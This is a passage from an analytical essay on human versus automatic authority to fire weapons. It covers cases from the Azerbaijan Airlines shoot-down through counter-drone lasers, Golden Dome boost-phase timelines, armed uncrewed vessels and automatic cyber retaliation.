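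Russia's admission took much longer. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet from Baku tried to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while air defences there were firing at Ukrainian drones. The damaged plane flew across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

Three days later Putin apologised by telephone for a "tragic incident" and said that air defences had been working, but did not take responsibility, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024). The next day President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan demanded an apology, an admission of guilt, punishment for those responsible, and compensation (Fortune, 2024). During the dispute Azerbaijan suspended flights to several Russian cities, closed Russian cultural centres and threatened to go to international courts, according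 to Euromaidan Press' *Putin admits for first time Russia shot down Azerbaijani passenger jet* (2025).

Putin first acknowledged Russia's responsibility directly at a meeting with Aliyev in October 2025, as Meduza's *Putin admits Russian air defenses downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight last year* (2025) reported. He said that Russian air defences had been tracking three Ukrainian drones, that two missiles had exploded a few metres from the airliner, and that fragments had probably hit it. He also blamed a "technical malfunction", according to FLYING's *Russia Admits to Azerbaijan Flight Shootdown*.

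Azerbaijan and Russia announced a settlement on 15 April 2026. The *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" and mentions compensation but gives no amount. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* notes that Baku dropped its demand for punishment.

"Unintended operation" is a diplomatic formula that Russia and Azerbaijan could both sign without naming a person, and it does not show that a Russian battery fired by itself. Neither government has published the weapon's mode, the data or an order to fire. An Azerbaijani news site, Minval, has published an anonymous letter containing a statement, supposedly by a Russian captain, that he authorised the missiles on orders from the defence ministry (MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines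 Flight 8243* (2025)). Nobody has verified the letter. If it is genuine, people decided to fire, and "unintended" can only mean that they did not intend to hit an airliner.

Azerbaijan had responded differently when it was in Russia's position. On 9 November 2020, during its war with Armenia, its forces shot down a Russian helicopter over Armenian territory, killing two of the crew. Azerbaijan apologised and offered compensation the same day, and the incident did little harm to its relations with Russia. A government that quickly admits a mistake removes doubt about whether it meant to fire. A false denial, like those of Iran and Russia, gives the other side reason to suspect that the attack was deliberate or that the government does not control its own forces.

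### What six cases without a war can prove

The six cases can show how governments avoided war, but they are too few to show that governments usually will. If every case had carried the same risk of war, a risk as high as 39 per cent in each would still produce six peaceful outcomes about one time in 20. The risks also differed. In four cases the shooter and the victim were friends, parts of the same force, or states with no reason to fight. Only Anderson's U-2 and Flight 655 involved armed rivals, and by the same test two peaceful outcomes are consistent with a risk of up to 78 per cent in each.

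People also seem to have fired the weapons in all six cases, although this is not certain in the Azerbaijani one. The replies were even more clearly human decisions, and some took months. No case shows what happens when a country mistakenly fires at a rival's aircraft and the rival's battery automatically fires back. The selection of cases may be biased, since people remember an accident that led to a war as the start of that war. The cases also differed in so many ways, including the governments' strength, their alliances and the number of dead, that the effects of these differences cannot be separated.

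### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Experiments can separate at least one of these factors. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether having people on board affects the response to a shoot-down. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, to seven teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response to the same event in a crisis between two invented countries. A missile from Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 aeroplane whose crew of four had died.

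| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended air or missile strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended only diplomacy, threats or a show of force | 4 | 0 |
| Planned a military recovery mission | 1, "if easy" | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had wanted strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with dead crews would have been 1 in 35. The split is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the sample is tiny.

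The teams' discussions help to explain their choices. The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to respond, since most worried that ignoring the loss would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. The other teams talked about the dead crew and about showing that nobody could kill Americans without consequences. Even so, they tried to limit the strikes. One chose a single missile site and another chose hangars, to avoid casualties. On the team that recommended hitting just one site, an officer argued for waiting before using force, but the others overruled him.

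A survey of 158 US military officers gave similar results. Lin-Greenberg offered them five possible responses, from no action to a limited airstrike, and varied whether the aircraft was a drone or crewed and, if crewed, what happened to the pilot. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. This suggests that shooting at a person provokes a stronger response than shooting at a machine, even if the person survives.

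Governments have sometimes shown restraint after losing a drone. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone in 2019, Trump cancelled a planned airstrike and the United States launched a cyberattack instead.

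The games are weaker evidence about mistaken firing than about deliberate attacks, because the players had no reason to think that Katunia had fired by accident, and no team received an apology, a denial or a telephone call. The players were all American and were advising a commander who had no domestic public to answer to. The games did not include Katunia's response, so they show only the first step of an exchange. An apology might have changed the minds of the three teams that wanted strikes, but the experiment did not test this.

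Lin-Greenberg also found a drawback in another wargame, where players who expected no retaliation were readier to shoot down a rival's drone. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report of a talk on his later book, describes the overall effect as more frequent but usually less intense confrontations. For air defence, this means that a battery may safely use a lower standard of evidence only against an object that is certainly a drone. Identification can fail, as it did in the Red Sea when *Gettysburg* mistook crewed jets for missiles.

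### What gave governments time

Kennedy had one night to decide whether to strike back because the retaliation plan sent the decision to him, the pilots who would have carried out a strike waited for an order, and Soviet crews did not fire again that evening. He could not ask Khrushchev directly whether Moscow had ordered the shot, and written messages between them took hours. According to the summary record of the evening meeting, he did not approve a draft message about the U-2.

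The Washington–Moscow hotline, a teleprinter link, opened in 1963 as a result of the Cuban missile crisis. Its first serious use came during the Six-Day War in June 1967, including after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats mistakenly attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* off Egypt, killing 34 people. When the United States sent carrier aircraft to the ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that the Soviets, who backed Egypt, would not think America was joining the war. The message took minutes to send and was meant to prevent the kind of misreading Khrushchev had feared over Maultsby's flight.

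A hotline helps only if someone uses it in time. Russia and Israel had one in 2018, but Russia said Israel used it to give less than a minute's warning. India and Pakistan have long had a line between their military headquarters. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. India did not publicly acknowledge the launch until two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had not been told at once. Pakistan had tracked the missile, and the people in charge chose not to retaliate even though India had not explained the launch. Their decision did more than the hotline to prevent a clash.

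In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which aims to prevent encounters that could lead either side to fire. Their ships had been shadowing and crowding each other for years, and in 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other. Crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and aircraft may not make mock attacks on ships or fly aerobatics over them. Each side gives several days' notice of dangerous activities such as missile tests. The two navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés, and their officers meet every year to review incidents.

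These rules help a ship's crew tell an attack from a provocation. If friendly and neutral pilots never dive at ships or point weapons at them, an aircraft that does so is more likely to be attacking, and the crew gets stronger evidence to justify firing, and gets it sooner. This helps a computer as much as an officer, because both identify threats from how aircraft behave. A 1989 agreement between the same two governments extended the idea to accidental border crossings like Maultsby's and committed both sides to resolving them peacefully.

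The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement covers what ships and aircraft do but not the state of their weapons, so neither navy has to tell the other when a gun is in automatic mode. A captain who turns broadside to avoid a collision cannot know whether a person on the other ship decides when its guns fire.

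## Extending automatic authority to drones, homeland defence and cyberspace

A Phalanx in automatic mode fires at short range at fast objects approaching its own ship, with a crew on board who can stop it. Governments are extending similar authority to weapons that lack one or more of these limits.

| Use | Limits it loosens | Fielded | Planned or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone defence at home | Target type, place | Lasers and jammers at US bases and on the border | Faster approval of more systems |
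| Golden Dome | Reach, supervision | Older ground-based interceptors | Interceptors in orbit |
| Defence of uncrewed vessels and aircraft | Supervision | Ukrainian sea drones with anti-aircraft missiles, steered from shore | A much larger US uncrewed force |
| Automatic cyber response | Reach, target type | Blocking on the defender's own network | Automatic counterattack |

### Drones over American bases

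US military bases reported 230 drone incursions in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the base detected the drones but could not work out their purpose, and that nobody had the authority to act.

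Federal law gives special counter-drone powers only to designated facilities. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) notes that every base keeps the right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. But a drone that hovers and takes photographs does not clearly show either.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new counter-drone guidance on 8 December 2025, replacing several earlier directives, according to ExecutiveGov. It let commanders act beyond the fence line and counted unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat that can justify a shot. A Pentagon fact sheet quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* gives them discretion against "all manner of UAS threats" (UAS are drones).

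*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes two memos from the autumn of 2026 that sought to speed up approvals. The first, dated 28 September, told the offices that approve radio frequencies and weapon safety to treat delay as an operational risk. It also aimed to cut approval times for tested systems on military networks from months to days or weeks. The corrected version of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser.

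As Vincent describes them, neither memo changes the extent to which a weapon may fire by itself. That still depends on Directive 3000.09, which already exempts supervised defences at staffed bases from senior review. But the memos put pressure on the remaining checks, because an official's refusal of a request now goes on record as a risk, and Vincent mentions no matching duty to record the risk of a mistaken shot.

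### Two wrong targets in Texas

On 9 February 2026 US border officers near El Paso fired a laser, on loan from the Pentagon, at what they took to be a Mexican cartel's drone. An official told NPR that it now appears to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026), and a source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also called it a balloon. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed the city's airspace for a few hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a cartel drone and said the threat had been neutralized.

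Less than three weeks later, members of Congress disclosed that the military had used a laser to shoot down one of the same border agency's drones. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) quotes a joint government statement that called the drone a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace. The Associated Press also says that the earlier shot hit nothing, while NPR's source says that it brought the object down, but in either case the officers had chosen the wrong target.

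The second mistake resembles the German frigate *Hessen*'s attack on an American drone. Two agencies were using the same airspace, and the one with the weapon did not know about the other's flight. A shared flight record would have done more to prevent the mistake than a better laser.

People seem to have ordered both shots, but the mistakes are still relevant to automatic fire. A rule based on speed and direction, like the one Phalanx uses, would not work here, because a balloon, a friendly drone and a smuggler's drone are all small, slow objects near the border. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. Very few of them could have been about to attack anyone.

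The military's record has improved since then. On 25 and 26 August an Army laser disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. The military said they posed "a physical threat" to American personnel (The Jerusalem Post, *US military downs 3 cartel drones with laser near Texas border*). By 7 September the total had reached 11. Officials told CBS News (2026) that the number of drones in the area had fallen by about 75 per cent, and that they were now coordinating regularly with the FAA. The 75 per cent figure is the military's own and covers less than two weeks, and smugglers may have moved elsewhere.

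If the military's account of all 11 is correct, two of the 13 laser engagements publicly reported that year were mistakes, or 15 per cent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 45 per cent. Nobody died in any of the 13 engagements.

Forces at the border must also consider which country's airspace a drone is in, a question that seldom arises for a ship at sea. Corpi (2026), in *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*, reported that officials did not at first say whether the three drones disabled in August were over the United States or Mexico. Shooting at a drone over Mexico is a use of force in another country's airspace, even if the laser weapon is in Texas.

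### How much automation drones justify

Small drones leave defenders little time because radar often detects them late. A quadcopter flying at 20 m/s that appears 1 km away arrives in 50 seconds. One operator can check one such drone in that time, and a laser gives the operator another chance to stop because it has to stay on its target for several seconds. Thirty drones arriving together would overwhelm the same operator. The best military argument for automatic mode therefore applies to swarms, not to a single object drifting over a fence. A commander could limit automatic fire to moments when many drones approach at once, since balloons and hobbyists' drones rarely arrive in large groups.

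Some American bases are close to cities and airports, unlike forward bases in the Middle East, according to an expert quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and can dazzle a pilot far beyond it.

Ukraine can accept more automation because it closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. In 2025 a Ukrainian state fundraising platform began collecting money for Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that its developers say detects, tracks and fires at attack drones with almost no human involvement. They say a prototype has shot down several drones, but this claim comes only from people with an interest in selling the turret. Ukraine has fielded far more interceptor drones, which generally have a pilot, though software on some models takes over for the last part of the flight. Friendly drones are still at risk because both armies fly drones in great numbers.

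Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam, a laser that destroys rockets and drones, at the end of December 2025. The main cost of a mistaken Iron Dome launch is the wasted interceptor. A laser shot costs very little, so there is one less reason to be careful about firing. China displayed guns, missiles, lasers and microwave weapons against drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and said the equipment was in service. It has published little about who gives the order to fire.

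### Golden Dome and the first minutes of flight

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most ambitious part would place interceptors in orbit to hit long-range missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. *The Golden Dome Proposal*, a set of lecture slides (Lamb, 2026), puts this phase at two to five minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the flight through space that follows. During boost, the burning engine is easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys.

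The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) worked out the time budget for defending the continental United States against two North Korean missiles. The last two rows of the table subtract the longest rough times given earlier for a supervisor to check alone and to check with someone else.

| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
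|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | about 45 | about 30 |
| The system can first aim an interceptor | about 65 | about 45 |
| Last useful moment to hit the missile | about 260 | about 145 |
| **Seconds left for the interceptor's flight** | | |
| With no human decision | 195 | 100 |
| After a 35-second check by one person | 160 | 65 |
| After an 85-second check with someone else | 110 | 15 |

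APS concludes that even an interceptor launched at the earliest useful moment must be fired "almost automatically". Taking 30 seconds to decide would shorten a fast interceptor's reach against the Hwasong-15 by about 120 km, and ships and aircraft cannot safely wait much closer to North Korea to make up the difference.

Interceptors in orbit face the same limit. APS estimates that the United States would need at least 1,600 of them to stop a single Hwasong-18, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. That estimate already assumes almost automatic firing. If an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, the area it covers is proportional to the square of that time. A delay that cut flight time from 100 seconds to 70 would then double the number needed, to about 3,300. Against ten missiles launched together, the number would rise from about 16,000 to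 about 33,000. This simple scaling ignores the time an interceptor needs to get up to speed, which would make the effect of the delay larger.

### What officials say about advance authority

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as a threat grows. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went much further in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), arguing that the timelines are too short for anyone to be in the loop or on it, and that no command centre would have a complete picture of the battle. A director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described something in between, telling Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a firing crew from a dozen to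 two.

Porter was describing a massed attack by a major power that was also jamming communications and feeding false data to the sensors. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) suggests that the programme's aims are now narrower. Porter said that a defence against one or two missiles has about 20 minutes for each, which is plenty of time for a person to decide. Full autonomy is therefore hard to justify for interceptions in space during a small attack. The argument for full autonomy in the boost phase holds whatever the size of the attack, because the time limit depends on how long the engines burn.

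This creates a problem for Guetlein's plan. A decapitation strike aims to kill a country's leaders before they can respond, so it would probably come while the system was still on its peacetime setting. A boost-phase defence that waits for a person to approve firing would probably miss it, while one that does not wait would have to stay in automatic mode in peacetime, when nearly every rocket it detects is harmless. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, ask who decides that the threat has grown, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change of setting. They found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon.

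### What a mistaken interception would mean

Physics Today's *Boost-phase defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles* notes that a launch the sensors detect may be a missile or a peaceful space launch. There were more than 300 attempts to reach orbit worldwide in 2025, some of them carrying astronauts, and no country has ever fired a long-range missile at the United States. By the reasoning used for Patriot, any automatic shot in such a year would have been a mistake.

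Advance notice of launches helps only if it reaches the people or machines that need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia and other countries that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed. People had several minutes to realise that one rocket heading away from Russia was not an attack, whereas a boost-phase system would have less than a minute to distinguish such a rocket from an attack.

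Interceptors that missed would also fall to earth. APS points out that the defence might have to engage North Korean missiles hundreds of kilometres inside China, and that its spent stages would fall in China or Russia. The Chinese and Russian governments called the programme deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) expect both countries to build countermeasures that are well within their reach, and warn that the system would encourage destabilising responses.

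Supporters of the shield argue that one interception early in flight stops every warhead on the missile, while later defences struggle with decoys. The existing ground-based system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, none of which used a realistic set of decoys. But even Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief who wants American control of space, called hunting boosters from orbit "a fool's errand", with less than a 1 per cent chance that any given interceptor would be close enough to reach one.

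Nobody has to settle the question of authority this year. The orbital constellation does not yet exist (Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*), and 12 companies have agreements to build prototypes by 2028. The first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)). Guetlein now says the Pentagon will not build the orbital layer unless it is "affordable and scalable" (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*). In August he warned that work could stop in October without new money from Congress (Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026)).

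### Weapons that defend machines

Ukraine put anti-aircraft missiles on some of its explosive sea drones because Russian helicopters and jets were hunting them. Ukrainian military intelligence said that one shot down a Russian helicopter on 31 December 2024 and that others destroyed a Su-30 fighter in May 2025. Operators steer these boats remotely. Because the two countries are openly at war, the operators may lawfully attack Russian military aircraft whether or not the boat is in danger, so it hardly matters whether the law allows force to defend an uncrewed vessel.

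Uncrewed craft are sometimes seized in peacetime. In the summer of 2022 Iranian ships twice seized small, unarmed American surveillance boats called Saildrones, which carry no crew. A US patrol ship and a helicopter persuaded the Iranians to release the first boat within hours, and the Iranians returned the two taken in the second seizure a day later. In 2016 China took an American underwater glider near the Philippines and gave it back after five days. If these craft had been able to shoot, they might have killed sailors to protect equipment that the United States recovered within days.

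American rules allow force to protect designated property, and uncrewed ships can be worth protecting. A large one may carry dozens of missiles, or the radar that warns a crewed ship nearby. If rivals learn that they can seize such vessels without risk, they will seize more of them. But force must still be necessary, and an uncrewed vessel has options that a crewed one does not. It can erase its data, sink itself or accept the first hit. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that governments tolerate losing a machine much better than losing people, so a vessel that kills an aircrew to protect itself loses one of the main advantages of having no crew.

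Automatic weapons that fired only at missiles and uncrewed attackers would avoid most of this difficulty. Destroying a missile kills nobody unless the interceptor hits a bystander, so the owner would not have to decide how many lives a boat is worth. A pilot who had launched a missile could return and fire again, but in peacetime the delay would give the owner's government time to respond.

Supervision is the harder problem. A small uncrewed boat with its radar 5 metres above the water detects a low missile about 18 km away. At 300 m/s, that leaves 61 seconds before impact, compared with about 90 seconds for a destroyer. A satellite link adds only about half a second to each exchange, but jamming can cut it completely. One operator may also be watching several boats. If missiles approach three of them at once and each check takes 35 seconds, the operator has time for just one, and the other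 two are supervised in name only.

The vessel then needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. There is an argument for letting a warship full of sailors fire, but an uncrewed boat can hold fire against anything that might have people on board without putting a crew at risk. Since 2023, American policy has exempted the defence of uncrewed vehicles from senior review without requiring such a rule.

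The number of these vehicles is likely to grow. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans a new command that will bring together the services' scattered drone programmes and should reach its first operational stage by October 2027. Its stated aim is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed forces. The case for killing anyone to protect an uncrewed vehicle weakens as the vehicles get cheaper. China showed large uncrewed submarines and combat drones at its 2025 parade, but it is unclear what they are allowed to do if someone tries to capture them.

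### Automatic replies in cyberspace

Attacks on computer networks can spread too fast for people to decide on a response, which is a good argument for automatic defence. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Software that blocks suspicious traffic or disconnects an infected machine is now common, and it acts on the defender's own equipment. If it makes a mistake, it cuts off a legitimate user, which can be serious in a hospital or on a warship, but the defender can usually undo it.

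No government has publicly admitted giving software standing authority to counterattack the machine that seems responsible for a cyberattack. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which could block attacks automatically and might also strike back. The agency never confirmed this. A secret presidential directive from 2012, which Snowden also leaked, gave the defence secretary, rather than software, standing authority to act outside American networks in an emergency without first asking the president.

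A defender can shoot down a missile without knowing who launched it, because the missile itself is the danger. A defender can also block an attack on a network without knowing who is behind it. Striking back requires identifying the attacker, but attackers usually work through computers that belong to somebody else.

In at least two past cases, an automatic reply to a cyberattack could have hit the wrong country at a tense moment. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, partly through a connection in the Middle East. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged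 Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

An automatic response can also do harm when the defender has identified the right target. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to remove another worm and install the missing security update. It spread so aggressively that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over internet addresses that criminals were using, and accidentally cut off millions of innocent users of the same service. Lawyers and engineers had prepared that operation in advance, and software reacting within a second would have no time for such preparation.

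A flood of traffic can fill a network's connection before the traffic reaches any filter, so supporters of striking back argue that blocking is not enough. But such floods often last for hours, long enough for people to ask internet providers to stop the traffic upstream or to approve action against particular machines. The time pressure that justifies Phalanx is therefore mostly absent from the one kind of cyber response that resembles returning fire.

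Many international lawyers hold that a state that retaliates against the wrong country is responsible for the mistake, even if it acted in good faith. A state may be able to plead necessity for acting against an unknown attacker, but only if the action is needed to prevent grave and imminent harm and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. An automated program would have to determine whether both conditions were met, possibly without knowing who owns the target computer or what it is used for.

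Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets its police and armed forces enter and disable foreign servers used in serious cyberattacks. An independent body must normally approve each operation first, but in urgent cases officials may act and report to it afterwards. The law is due to take full effect by 2027.
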